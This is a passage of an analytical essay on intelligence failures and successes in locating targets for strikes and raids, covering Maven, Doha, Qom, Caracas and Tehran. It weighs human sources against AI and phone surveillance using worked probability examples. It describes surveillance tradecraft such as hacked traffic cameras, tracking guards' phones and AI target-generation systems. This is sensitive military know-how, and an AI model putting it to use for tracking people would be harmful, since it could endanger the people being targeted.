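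Counts of civilians killed are also uncertain. After a strike near the Somali town of El Buur in April 2018, the US military announced that it had killed five "terrorists". The Intercept (2019) reports that the military took a year to acknowledge that two of the dead were a woman and a child.

The early software was also poor. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi uses for much of the history, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Somalia may have been easier, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Military Times gives later Pentagon figures, published in 2024, of about 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts. These numbers are all old by the standards of AI. They also measure whether the software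 can find a truck or a person in a picture, not whether it can tell who the person is.

The Airwars figures do not separate strikes supported by an informant from strikes that relied on drones alone, so they cannot show whether human confirmation became rarer as the number of strikes more than doubled. A decline would be expected, because human sources are scarce.

A raid in Syria suggests that targets are checked unevenly. In October 2019, American special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. An official of the Kurdish-led forces allied with the Americans said at the time that a source working for those forces had brought out al-Baghdadi's underwear for a DNA test. About 300 metres from the compound, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed,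 and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two of the men and blew off the right arm of the third, Barakat. The US military rejected his claim that he was a civilian casualty and never released the results of a second review.

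## Doha, 2025: a predicted meeting and targets who survived

On 9 September 2025, Israeli aircraft fired missiles at a compound in Doha, the capital of Qatar, where Israel expected the leaders of Hamas to meet. The senior leaders survived. Safa's *A Year since Israel's Attempt to Assassinate Hamas's Negotiating Delegation in Doha* (2026) lists the dead as Humam al-Hayya, a son of Hamas's chief negotiator, Khalil al-Hayya; Jihad Lubad, who ran the negotiator's office; three bodyguards; and a Qatari security officer, Badr al-Humaidi. The strike had only a handful of intended targets, all of them well known, so it did not fail because there were too many to check.

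### What Israel expected

Hamas's negotiators had reportedly gathered to discuss an American ceasefire proposal, according to CSIS's *Israel Strikes Hamas in Qatar* (2025). Israel believed all of Hamas's leaders outside Gaza would attend, including Khalil al-Hayya and Khaled Mashaal, according to The Irish Times' *‘No indication’ Doha strike killed Hamas leadership, says Israel*. The cabinet had decided in January to target the leaders in Qatar, as Israel Hayom's *Israeli official* (2025) reports, so the planners had eight months to prepare.

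The prediction came mainly from Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. The Jewish Chronicle's *Mossad did oppose the Doha strike* reports that Shin Bet and the military thought their intelligence was accurate and the strike had a good chance of success. Neither has disclosed whether anyone saw the leaders enter the building, or what the evidence was, such as an intercepted invitation or a set of phone locations. No public account mentions a human source inside the compound.

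It is therefore unclear what Israel knew about the leaders' position at launch. Ynet's *Mossad opposed Qatar ground operation* reports that the aircraft fired ballistic missiles from over the Red Sea. That is more than 1,000 kilometres from Doha, so the missiles were probably in the air for several minutes. Even if a sighting was correct at launch, a leader could have walked to another room before the missiles hit.

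Soon after the strike, The Jerusalem Post heard off the record that it had killed several leaders, but by 1 a.m. its Israeli sources had turned pessimistic. Hamas's own statement that the leaders had survived proved little at first, because it had falsely denied the deaths of leaders before. Al-Hayya's survival is no longer in doubt. Hamas named him its overall leader in July 2026, as al-Mughrabi (2026) reports in *Who is Hamas' new leader Khalil Al-Hayya?*

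### Another room

The best-known explanation appeared the next day. In *Did Hamas leaders escape Israeli strike by leaving their phones behind?*, Kleiman cites unnamed Arab outlets as saying that the leaders left their phones on the table when they went to another room for afternoon prayers, and that this misled the Israelis tracking them.

Mahmoud Qomati, a senior politician in Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement allied with Hamas, gave a different version under his own name. He says in The National's *Hamas leaders escaped Israel's Doha strike by ditching phones, Hezbollah reveals* (2025) that before the meeting began, the leaders agreed to leave their phones with their bodyguards and talk in another room. In his version, they survived because of a deliberate precaution, not by luck as in the prayer story.

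Qomati was repeating what Hamas had told Hezbollah, and he was guessing that Israel had aimed at the phones. The deaths of three bodyguards fit his account, but bodyguards would probably have been near the negotiator's office even if he was wrong. Israel has not confirmed that it was tracking phones.

### Another building

Other accounts say the leaders were outside the targeted building. Kleiman notes that within a day of the strike, the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that they were in a separate residence. A senior Qatari source said much the same in Ynet's *Qatari official narrowly escapes Israeli airstrike*, adding that the dead included aides who were preparing material for an upcoming leadership meeting.

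The most detailed version comes from Hamas's internal inquiry, which two Turkish outlets described about a month later. Ynet's *Hamas leaders dodged Israeli strike in Qatar moments before attack* summarises their reports. The leaders arrived one by one, in disguise. Security staff took their personal devices and gave them secured phones. Humam al-Hayya then insisted that they move to another building, where the discussion began at 2:12 p.m. The missiles struck at 3:46 p.m., and Humam, who had stayed behind, was the first to die.

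In September 2026 the Arabic channel Alaraby TV broadcast an investigation that also placed the delegation in a separate building nearby. According to Gulf Times' *Alaraby airs special investigative report 9/9... Israel’s Failed Attempt* (2026), the programme included testimony from the official responsible for the delegation's security and reported that the meeting place had changed several days before the attack.

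These accounts agree on a separate building but conflict on much else. According to the Turkish reports, Hamas received the American proposal about 15 hours before the strike and only then arranged to meet. If that is right, the location can't have changed several days earlier, unless the delegation had already moved its usual meeting place. The Qatari source describes preparations for a meeting, but according to the inquiry the meeting had been going on for 94 minutes.

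Accounts of the attack itself also conflict. The inquiry counted six strikes and concluded that the third killed a bodyguard trying to rescue the wounded. But a Hamas official who survived described about 12 rockets in less than a minute, according to Al Jazeera's *Leading Hamas official makes first comments since Israeli attack in Qatar*. That would have left the bodyguard only seconds to reach the wounded.

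The number of reports makes the case for a separate building look stronger than it is. Rosen (2026), in *A Year Later*, an Israeli article, tells the story of Humam's insistence again, but takes it from the same Turkish reports. The Qatari source and Alaraby may also have relied on the few Hamas members who were there. Those members know where they sat, but they have reasons to credit good security rather than luck, and to conceal any specific warning. (The Irish Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that Egypt and Turkey had told Hamas's leaders in the preceding weeks to tighten their security.)

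The separate-building explanation is better supported than the prayer story, which has no named source, but the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Explanations of a failed strike can also change quickly. In October 2026 Israel bombed a flat in Gaza to try to kill the Hamas leader Ali al-Amoudi. Al-Manar's *Did Hamas Succeed in Misleading Israel?* (2026) relays an Israeli television report that he had left the day before and that a double agent might have misled Israel. Eleven days later, Halabi (2026), in *Israeli strike targeted Hamas leader dubbed ‘Sinwar’s successor,’ but he survived*, cited a senior official who said that al-Amoudi had been in the flat and had survived with moderate injuries. If the official is right, Israel had the correct location, and the failure can't be explained by a double agent misleading Israel about it.

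### Shin Bet's review and the choice of weapon

About three weeks after the Doha strike, Ynet's *Shin Bet probes intelligence failures in Qatar strike against Hamas leaders* reported that Shin Bet had begun a special internal review. The review was examining the reliability of the intelligence on the leaders' location and the recommendation to use precision munitions, which had destroyed only part of the building. Shin Bet has not published its findings.

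The choice of weapons can explain the survival of the leaders only if the leaders were in or very near the part of the building left standing, which fits the account that they were in another room. If they were in a different villa, a heavier weapon would have killed them only by destroying that villa too. The compound had five villas, and embassies stood within a few hundred metres. Kleiman reports that Israel chose precision weapons to limit civilian casualties.

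Ynet also wrote in its article on the review that the targets were reportedly elsewhere, but did not specify where. This is the closest Israeli support for the claim that they were in a separate building, but Ynet may have been repeating the Arab reports.

### A meeting, a phone and a person

The competing accounts imply different mistakes, and a human source could have corrected some of them much more easily than others.

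| If the leaders | The planners were wrong about | A possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Left the room to pray | The last few minutes | Someone watching the room, able to report at once |
| Left their phones with bodyguards | Who was with the phones | Someone who could see the leaders' faces |
| Moved to another building before 2:12 p.m. | The building | A guard or neighbour who saw them cross the compound |
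| Had changed the meeting place days earlier | The address | An ordinary report from an informant that week |

News of a planned meeting gives a time and perhaps an address, and the participants can change both. A phone signal is more current but, as in Takhar, it doesn't show who has the phone. To know that a man is in the room, someone has to see him or hear his voice there shortly before the missiles arrive.

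Signals from several leaders' phones can be closer to one observation than to several, because one security rule can separate all the leaders from their phones at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other intelligence makes it 70 percent likely that five leaders are in a building, and that all five phones are there too. The phones would all be there 90 percent of the time if the leaders were inside, and 50 percent of the time if they were elsewhere, because their guards often make them leave their phones behind. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, which raises the probability to 81 percent. An analyst who wrongly counted each phone as separate evidence of that strength would get 98 percent. A rule that two officers must confirm a target's location, like the one reported in the Tehran case, would add little if both officers relied on the same phones.

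Guards' phones are even weaker evidence. Israeli officials told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Iran restricted its guards' phones in 2025 because it suspected Israel was using them to track leaders. The officials called the restriction a temporary setback, since guards check their phones as soon as their shifts end. But by then a guard may have left the man he protects.

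By Hamas's account, there was more than an hour and a half to report that the Doha meeting had changed buildings. A source inside the meeting would have been best placed to correct the error, but might have been unable to do so because security staff had taken everyone's devices. Taking the devices also made the phones a misleading guide to where the participants were.

### The disagreement among the agencies

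Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, would normally have handled a target in Qatar, but its director, David Barnea, opposed the strike. *Now it's Bibi v. the Mossad!* (Shih, Rubin and colleagues, Washington Post, 2025) cites two Israelis who said Mossad had declined to carry out its own plan to kill the leaders with agents on the ground. Barnea wanted to protect his agency's relationship with Qatar, which was mediating between Israel and Hamas. The Jewish Chronicle reports that he also feared for the 48 hostages in Gaza, about 20 of whom Israel believed were alive, and that he objected to the timing but not to killing Hamas leaders in Qatar.

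The Jerusalem Post disputes part of this, arguing that Barnea could not have refused an order without resigning. It also argues that only aircraft were ready once the government decided to act immediately, because a killing by agents takes long preparation. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a director who argues against a plan early enough may never be ordered to carry it out.

These objections would have applied even if the five leaders had been where Shin Bet expected. No public account reports that Barnea doubted the location, so the failure does not show that he judged the intelligence better than Shin Bet did. The same is true of the military's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, who worried about derailing the negotiations.

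The diplomatic dispute may still have weakened the intelligence. An unnamed source told Israel Hayom that Mossad's capabilities were far superior to Shin Bet's, and that this gap might explain the poor result. The source spoke after the failure, when people had reason to assign blame. But the argument is plausible, because agents sent to kill a man in person have to find him first, whereas a missile crew over the Red Sea relies on others' reports. Shih and colleagues say it is unclear whether a ground operation would have had a better chance.

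Accounts also differ on the role of military intelligence. Ynet describes it as minor, while The Jewish Chronicle calls Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, an important part of the preparations. If the unit was important, intercepts and phone data probably were too, but that wouldn't prove the missiles were aimed at phones.

Shin Bet had its own reasons to want the operation. The Jewish Chronicle reports that it was trying to restore its reputation after failing to prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Jerusalem Post reports that some in the security system worried that Shin Bet's acting head, who hoped for a permanent appointment, might unconsciously go along with what Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted. Such pressures can make uncertain intelligence seem more certain, but neither article shows that this happened here.

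### Qom, 2026: a meeting without a room

On 3 March 2026, three days after the killing of Khamenei, Israel bombed a building in the Iranian city of Qom that belonged to the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who choose the supreme leader. Najafizada and Wallace (2026), in *Israel Struck Iran Assembly of Experts While They Met, Kan Says*, report conflicting claims from that day. A senior Israeli official told the broadcaster Kan that the assembly was meeting to pick a successor. One Iranian news agency denied there was a meeting, and another said members were voting remotely. A third reported that the building was empty, according to Shafaq News' *Strikes hit Qom as Israel targets Iran’s leadership council*.

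The Washington Post's later account, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, supports the Iranian reports on the main point. Israel had said it expected dozens of assembly members to be gathering in the building. The strike destroyed it, but the members were unhurt because they had met online. An Israeli defence official said the aim had been to stop the assembly from meeting, not to kill its members.

Part of that explanation matches what an Israeli official told Axios on the day: "We wanted to prevent them from picking a new supreme leader," as quoted in Iran International's *Israel bombs council during vote count for Iran's next supreme leader*. But killing the members would also have prevented the choice, and the same official said the strike came during the vote count. Five days later, the Israeli military threatened to target anyone who took part in the selection, according to OPB's *Israel hits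 Iran's oil depots as clerics say consensus reached* (2026). The threat makes it harder to accept the claim that Israel meant to spare the members, though it does not prove what the earlier strike was for.

The stated aim also affects whether the strike counts as an intelligence failure. If Israel wanted to kill the members, it was wrong about where they were. An empty building would not be an intelligence failure if Israel wanted only to deny them a meeting place, although they did not need the building to meet.

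The official may have been right about the vote count, since clerics can vote from different places. An inside source could have truthfully confirmed the meeting's date, participants and purpose even though the building was empty. It would have been more useful to ask where each member would be when he voted. Fortune's *Iran’s Assembly of Experts picks 56-year-old Mojtaba Khamenei as next supreme leader* (2026) reports that Iranian authorities announced the assembly's choice of Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 9 March, six days after the strike.

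## Caracas, 2026: an official who reported the president's whereabouts

On 3 January 2026, two months before Israel bombed the empty building in Qom, American soldiers flew into Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, at a fortified compound. The Americans knew several places where he might sleep, and a source inside his government reportedly told them where he was. The raid is the clearest recent case of an inside source identifying which of several likely places a target was in. It is much weaker evidence about checking a machine's prediction, because nobody has disclosed whether software helped produce the list of places.

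### What the Americans collected

The fullest account is DT Next's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro*, a reprinted New York Times article. A CIA team slipped into Venezuela in August 2025 and moved around Caracas undetected for months. The U.S. embassy had closed, so the officers had no diplomatic cover. The CIA built a detailed pattern of life for Maduro from the team's work, a human source close to him and a fleet of stealth drones. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Americans knew where Maduro moved, what he ate and what pets he kept.

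Other agencies worked on the same target. According to Defense One's *US spy agencies contributed to operation that captured Maduro* (2026), the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, helped with geolocation and watched for signs that Venezuela was moving troops or switching on radars. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps, also took part.

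The human source worked in the Venezuelan government and tracked Maduro in the days and moments before his capture, according to L'Orient Today's *CIA source within the Venezuelan government helped locate Maduro* (2026). Two people cited in a report on Magzter said the source "was poised to pinpoint his exact location" during the operation. That wording leaves open whether a final report arrived. The public accounts don't give the source's job, and a minister, a guard or a driver might have known where the president was sleeping.

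In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that a "flawless intelligence picture", built on cyber operations, had helped soldiers locate Maduro (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). This doesn't contradict the earlier reports, since a hacked device and an official could both reveal where he was. But CIA officials' statements are a poor guide to which source mattered more, because both accounts suit the agency. Its director, John Ratcliffe, had promised to prioritise recruiting human sources, and Ellis was promoting a cyber centre that Ratcliffe had upgraded shortly before the raid.

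Maduro seems to have worried more about devices than people. In September 2025, according to Just Security's *U.S. Intelligence in a Post-Maduro Venezuela*, he boasted that the Americans could not hack his Chinese phone. Even if that was true, someone who knew which house he had gone to could still report it.

### Six to eight places to sleep

As tension rose, Maduro rotated among six to eight locations, and the Americans sometimes learned only late in the evening where he intended to stay. Delta Force, the Army unit that carried out the raid, had rehearsed in a full-scale model of just one of these locations. The military therefore needed confirmation that he was at that compound before launching the raid.

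Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maduro is equally likely to be at any of six sites. A raid on the compound on a random night, based on his routine alone, would have a 17 percent chance of finding him. Now suppose a source names one site every evening and is right 85 percent of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other five.

Over 600 nights, Maduro sleeps at the compound on 100, and the source correctly names it on 85 of them. On the other 500 nights, the source wrongly names it on 15. The source therefore names the compound on 100 nights and is right on 85 of them, so its report raises the chance that he is there from 17 to 85 percent. That is a gain of 68 points, compared with 23 for the driver's yes in the earlier example. An inside source helps most when a service knows a target's habits but those habits leave several possibilities.

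As with the driver, the gain depends on asking an open question. If the handler asks only whether Maduro is at the compound, and the source gives the wrong answer 15 percent of the time, the source will give 75 false yeses instead of 15. A yes then raises the chance that Maduro is there to just 53 percent. The same happens if a source who has lost track of Maduro always guesses the compound because it is his best-known home.

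Months of watching can still improve the result. If the pattern of life showed that Maduro spent half his nights at the compound and split the rest evenly among the other five sites, the source's unprompted report would raise the chance that he was at the compound from 50 to 97 percent.

The planners could also wait. President Trump had authorised the operation from as early as 25 December and left the timing to the military. In the example with six equally likely sites, there is an 81 percent chance that Maduro would use the compound at least once in the nine nights from then to the raid. Bad weather ruled out several of those nights, but a report that he was elsewhere would usually only have delayed the raid. At Dora Farms in 2003, officials believed they had one night to kill Saddam Hussein, which made it much harder to reject a doubtful report.

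### The last hours

On 2 January, officials gave the first approvals to launch aircraft at about 4:30 p.m. Washington time, without committing to the raid. For the next six hours they monitored the weather and Maduro's whereabouts. Trump gave the final order at 10:46 p.m., which was 11:46 p.m. in Caracas, and the helicopters reached the compound at 2:01 a.m. local time.

A location that was correct when Trump gave the order could have been wrong two and a quarter hours later, especially if someone had warned Maduro. As the aircraft approached, the agencies concluded that nobody had. The soldiers also received live intelligence from colleagues on the ground and in the air, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded*. Commanders could in principle have turned the helicopters around if Maduro had left, whereas nobody could recall the cruise missiles fired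 at Dora Farms.

### What is known about Claude

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in the operation (reprinted in To Vima, 2026). People familiar with the matter said the military had used it through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, the company behind Maven, but they did not describe a specific task.

Two sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the active operation, not only in the preparations (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude did, or whether its use was connected to Palantir. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

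Anthropic said it could not comment on whether Claude had been used in any specific operation, and that every use had to comply with its usage policies. The Journal noted that the company's guidelines prohibited using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied. Outsiders cannot judge whether it had without knowing what Claude was used for. The Defense Department declined to comment to the Journal.

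A senior administration official told Axios that after the raid, Anthropic had asked whether its software was used, which the official took as a sign that the company might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department.

None of these sources says that Claude located Maduro. The reports that it was used would be accurate even if it only summarised documents or translated messages that night. If it ranked his likely sleeping places, the human source would have been checking a machine prediction, but there is no public evidence that Claude did this. Ellis praised AI in general terms for bringing speed and scale to cyber operations, but did not say how the CIA had used it against Maduro.

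### What soldiers can check and a bomb cannot

Soldiers on a capture raid can look at the man in the room before deciding what to do with him, and they can leave him alive if he is the wrong man. In Takhar, by contrast, the aircraft killed Zabet Amanullah without anyone getting close enough to ask who he was. At the compound in Caracas, soldiers reached Maduro about three minutes after blowing open the door and reported him in custody about two minutes later. They had brought an FBI negotiator in case he locked himself in a safe room.

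A mistaken identity therefore does less harm in a raid, but a wrong address can still do a great deal. More than 150 aircraft took part. Warplanes bombed radars and air defences to clear a path, and the helicopters exchanged fire with Venezuelan forces as they approached. Much of this would have happened even if Maduro had been elsewhere in the city. If raids relied on the invented source who is right 85 percent of the time, about one in seven would reach the compound and find him gone. The soldiers would discover the mistake within minutes, but by then people would already be dead and Maduro would know that troops were looking for him.

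The death toll is still uncertain. Diosdado Cabello, Venezuela's interior minister, put it at 100 or more, according to Daily Sabah's *Venezuela revises US attack death toll up to at least 100* (2026). Cuba said that 32 members of its military and intelligence services had died, and Venezuela's defence minister later said that 47 Venezuelan soldiers had. Airwars recorded up to five civilian deaths. These counts total about 84, so Cabello's figure may be rounded or may include deaths missing from the others. No Americans died, and about half a dozen soldiers were injured.

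In January, a strike on an apartment building in Catia La Mar, on the coast near Caracas, killed Rosa González, who was about 80, and badly burned her neighbour Tibisay Suárez, an 80-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Airwars (2026) raised its civilian count in October, after relatives reported that Suárez had died in April. It lists three more deaths: two men in a car near an airport at Charallave, and a woman near a transmission tower in El Hatillo. A Venezuelan news outlet identified one of the men as a member of the armed forces, so the civilian total may be four.

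The investigative group Bellingcat found that the missile in Catia La Mar was from the AGM-88 series, designed to home in on radar. Satellite images suggested that the Venezuelan military had kept air-defence launchers about 500 metres from the building. The two women died even though the Americans were right about where Maduro was.

The command responsible for the attack had no system for receiving reports of civilian harm, according to Airwars' *U.S. Military Command That Attacked Venezuela Gutted Its Civilian Harm Team*. This makes it harder for the military to learn what else it hit.

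### The $50 million reward

In August 2025, the month the CIA team arrived, the United States doubled its reward for information leading to Maduro's arrest to $50 million (Fatimah, 2025, *US doubles bounty on Venezuela's Maduro to $50 million*). Former officials mentioned the reward to the New York Times, but there is no public evidence that the source asked for or received it. *CIA source helped US track Maduro's location* (The Star, 2026), a BBC report based on CBS News, says it was unclear when the CIA had recruited the source. If the recruitment came before August, the larger reward was not the original motive.

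After the raid, Secretary of State Marco Rubio remarked, "I guess we saved $50 million," and Trump replied, "Don't let anybody claim it!" Raw Story's *Trump says he partially deserves $50M reward for capture of Venezuelan president* (2026) describes Trump's reply as a joke. The exchange is weak evidence that the source went unpaid, because the government would have good reason to keep a payment to a spy secret.

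A reward that depends on an arrest should make a source more careful than a fee for each report would. A source whose report sends soldiers to an empty house earns nothing and may expose himself. But the reward has this effect only if the source expects another chance.

Suppose the source thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Maduro is at the compound tonight. Pretending to be sure is worth $15 million on average. If the source thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a later night when Maduro will definitely be there, waiting is worth $40 million, so it pays to be honest. But if the source expects the guards to catch him soon and thinks the chance of a later opportunity is only 20 percent, waiting is worth $10 million. He then has a financial reason to exaggerate, when the service may also be in a hurry.

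### Telling the press

American officials did not keep the source's existence secret for long. On the day of the raid, The Boston Globe carried an early version of the New York Times article that mentioned a human source who could get close to Maduro. By the next day, news reports placed the source inside the government. *The continued mysteries surrounding the intelligence operation to seize Maduro* notes that intelligence services normally protect such sources, and that the disclosure led to intense speculation about the source's identity.

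Maduro's government stayed in place under his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, so the security services could look for the person who had betrayed him. Each published detail made the search easier. In an invented example, 400 people work for the president's household and guard, 40 of them learn each evening where he will sleep, and 10 of those could have sent a message shortly before the raid. Investigators who believed the news reports could cut their list from 400 suspects to 10. If there was only one source, at least nine of the 10 would be innocent, and they could face interrogation or prison. The danger would be greater in Iran, where courts have sentenced accused spies to death.

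The disclosure was less reckless if the CIA had already moved the source to safety, but no official has said publicly that it did.

Publicity can also help with recruitment. *CIA Director Who Played Key Role in Maduro's Capture Now Focuses on Cuba* (Castillo, 2026) describes Ratcliffe emphasising the CIA's part in the capture while Washington was calling on Cubans to work secretly with American intelligence. Gestión's *Director de la CIA* (2026) reports that on 5 December Ratcliffe said the people behind the Maduro operation were now working on Cuba, and urged its leaders to avoid Maduro's fate. A Cuban official might conclude from Caracas that the Americans would act on a good report, but might also notice that they had told reporters about their source within a day.

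## Tehran, 2026: the human source behind the strike on Khamenei

Eight weeks after American soldiers captured Maduro, Israeli missiles killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, at his compound in central Tehran. The United States and Israel had planned to attack at night, but they learned that his top advisers would gather there on the morning of 28 February 2026 and brought the attack forward. The CIA reportedly had a human source who helped establish that Khamenei would be present. Israel had used many of the same methods against Iran's leaders during the 12-day war the previous June.

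### The war of June 2025

Israel used AI and spies for different tasks in preparing its June 2025 attack on Iran. Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025) cites an intelligence officer who said Israel had been using AI since October 2024 to sift the data it had collected. His job was to list Iranian generals, including where they worked and spent their free time. Another official said the Mossad used spies to identify top nuclear scientists and members of the Revolutionary Guards.

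The lists were short. A team reviewing Iran's nuclear scientists began with 400 names and cut them to 100, mainly using documents the Mossad had stolen from an Iranian archive, according to The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*. By Iran's count, Israel killed 13 of the scientists. A small team can read 400 files one at a time, but could not have done so for the 37,000 names in Gaza.

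ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reports that the Mossad's files on 11 scientists included the location of each man's bedroom. Missiles hit those coordinates on 13 June and killed all 11. People rarely change bedrooms and most are in theirs at night, so an agent could have reported the location months earlier and still been right. The Mossad also gave its agents a lie-detector test after every task. It is doubtful that such tests reliably detect lies, and they can't show whether an honest agent's information is still current.

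Commanders who kept moving were harder to find. Most no longer carried phones, but their guards and drivers did, and some guards posted on social media. Khamenei, fearing assassinations, had ordered large teams of bodyguards, which gave Israel more phones to follow.

On 16 June, Israel tracked guards' phones to a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council in a bunker 100 feet under a mountainside in Tehran. President Masoud Pezeshkian and the others had arrived in separate cars without phones, and their guards waited outside. Israeli jets dropped six bombs on the entrances. The blasts killed a few guards, but everyone in the bunker crawled out alive through a hole in the debris. Israel had the right place and time, but the strike failed because the bunker protected the people inside.

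Accounts of the June strikes sometimes differ. The New York Times reports that Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, died in a bunker where he had gathered his staff. A former Israeli officer told the Washington Post, in the report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Israel adjusted the strike as Hajizadeh moved from an office to a nearby apartment. ProPublica describes a fake Israeli message that summoned senior commanders to a bunker, where a strike killed 20 people. If that is right, Israel did not have to predict the meeting because it had called it.

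### Cameras, bodyguards and a new AI platform

*Years of surveillance, minutes of execution*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, gives the most detailed account of the surveillance before Khamenei's death. Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the encrypted pictures to servers in Israel. One camera showed where the guards at Khamenei's compound liked to park their own cars. Algorithms added details to a file on each guard, including his address, working hours, route to work and, most usefully, whom he usually protected.

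Files like these help locate a man through the people around him. If the guards who normally protect a minister all park near the compound on a Saturday morning, the minister is probably coming too. The inference fails if the guards have swapped shifts or someone has sent them there as a decoy.

Israel also used social network analysis on billions of data points to find people who were more important than their formal rank. It had penetrated the mobile phone networks too. Israeli officials told the Washington Post about other sources, including payment platforms and the databases in which Iran's security forces listed fallback headquarters for a crisis. Iran had made surveillance easier by routing its communications through central hubs so that it could cut off its citizens' internet access. Anyone who broke into a hub could also read messages from the regime's guards, advisers and relatives.

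The officials said that Israel had recruited insiders in the regime, and that a new, classified AI platform searched all this material for clues to the leaders' movements. They called the platform one of the most important advances in espionage of the past decade. Nobody has published its error rate. In NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), a senior Israeli defence official credited the hacked cameras with locating Khamenei, but NPR could not confirm the wider account of how Israel combined its data.

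An Israeli source described the system as an AI-powered "target production machine", according to ABC15, an American television station. It took in intercepts, images and human intelligence and produced a 14-digit grid coordinate for a team to validate. A coordinate that long can specify a point to within a metre, but it doesn't show how likely the targeted person is to be there.

Circular reporting is possible because the inputs included human intelligence. A CIA source would have been a more independent check than an Israeli informant only if the CIA had not passed that source's earlier reports to Israel. It may well have done so, since the United States and Israel had worked together against Iran for years.

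In 2025 The Irish Times described an earlier, nearly automated system for tracking Hassan Nasrallah, the Hezbollah leader whom Israel killed in 2024. It produced his location with near certainty once every 24 hours. Daily locations are frequent enough to learn a man's habits, but a missile crew also needs to know whether he has moved in the past hour.

### 27 and 28 February

Under the American and Israeli war plan, the opening attack was to kill Khamenei and his closest advisers, whom Israeli officials called the Group of Five. An American source said that Khamenei was originally expected to meet his advisers on Saturday evening (Landay, Stewart and colleagues, 2026, *Israel, US launched strikes as Iranian leader met with inner circle*). A night attack would have suited that schedule.

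Barnes, Bergman and colleagues report in the New York Times article *The CIA helped pinpoint a gathering of Iranian leaders. Then Israel struck* that the CIA then learned of a meeting on Saturday morning and, most importantly, that Khamenei would be at the site. The CIA passed this to Israel, and the two governments moved the attack to the morning.

Two people told the Financial Times that Israeli and American intelligence had confirmed the new plan. One said Israel's intelligence from hacked cameras and phone networks showed that the meeting was on schedule and that senior officials were on their way. Both said the Americans had something more concrete, a human source. The CIA declined to comment.

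President Trump gave the order at 3:38 p.m. on Friday in Washington (12:08 a.m. on Saturday in Tehran). It read, "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." Israeli jets took off at about 7:30 a.m. Tehran time. Their missiles hit the compound at around 9:40, according to Barnes and colleagues, or at 9:32, according to an official from Khamenei's office in leaked audio that The Jerusalem Post described.

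About nine and a half hours passed between the order and the strike. If the source's information lost half its value every six hours, as in the earlier example of the driver, a yes heard at midnight would have lost two-thirds of its value by the time of the strike. The planners needed fresher information, which pictures of officials' cars on the road could provide. Citing the New York Times, Bar (2026) writes in *What we know about Khamenei's killing one week on* that the CIA gave Israel details of Khamenei's location at dawn. Barnes and colleagues don't give a time. If Bar is right, the CIA also had fresh information, although it may not have come from the human source.

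Israel also disrupted parts of about a dozen phone masts near the compound, so that the guards' phones seemed busy to anyone trying to warn them. Depending on when the disruption began, the human source might have been unable to report seeing Khamenei leave at nine if they had only an ordinary phone.

A mistake about Khamenei's location would have had serious consequences. An American official told Landay and colleagues that the attack had to hit him first, out of concern that he would otherwise go into hiding. The words "no aborts" suggest that the war would have gone ahead even if the planners had learned he was absent, though they might still have changed the targets.

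### The confirmation and the correction

The intelligence confirmed that the advisers would meet and that Khamenei would be at the compound. It also corrected the time from evening to morning. The correction probably affected the result more than the confirmation did.

It was well known that Khamenei lived at the compound. Even without a spy, an analyst would have thought there was a fair chance he was home on an ordinary morning. It was harder to predict whether he would be above ground, because he had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not reach and had reportedly retreated to a bunker during the June war.

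Israeli officials believed Khamenei felt safer in daylight. If they were right, an attack that night might have come after the meeting had ended and he had gone underground. But Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, relays a New York Times report that he had told associates he would rather stay at his compound and die a martyr.

A source's correction must be strong enough to outweigh the prediction it contradicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planners give a Saturday morning meeting a 5 percent chance because all the evidence points to the evening. A source then mentions a morning meeting without prompting, which the source would do 60 percent of the time if the meeting was real and 2 percent if it was not. That likelihood ratio of 30 raises the chance of a morning meeting to only 61 percent.

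Cameras then show several officials' cars arriving at the compound on Saturday. If this happens on 90 percent of mornings with a meeting and 5 percent of mornings without one, the chance of a meeting rises to 97 percent. As at Dora Farms, the images are used to check a prediction that came from a human source.

Something like this may have happened in Tehran, but reports differ on who discovered the new time. CBS News' *CIA intelligence led to strike that killed Khamenei in Iran, source says* (2026) credits the CIA, as Barnes and colleagues do. Landay and colleagues and the Washington Post credit Israel. No account links the CIA's human source directly to the change of time.

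No account attributes the original forecast of an evening meeting to software. Israel could have learned of the meeting from an intercepted message or an informant. The strike is therefore good evidence that intelligence services combine human sources with machine surveillance, but it isn't a proven case of a human source correcting a machine prediction.

### Two officers and the same evidence

The Financial Times article also reports that Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers, working independently of each other, to confirm "with high certainty" that the target is at the location and who is with him.

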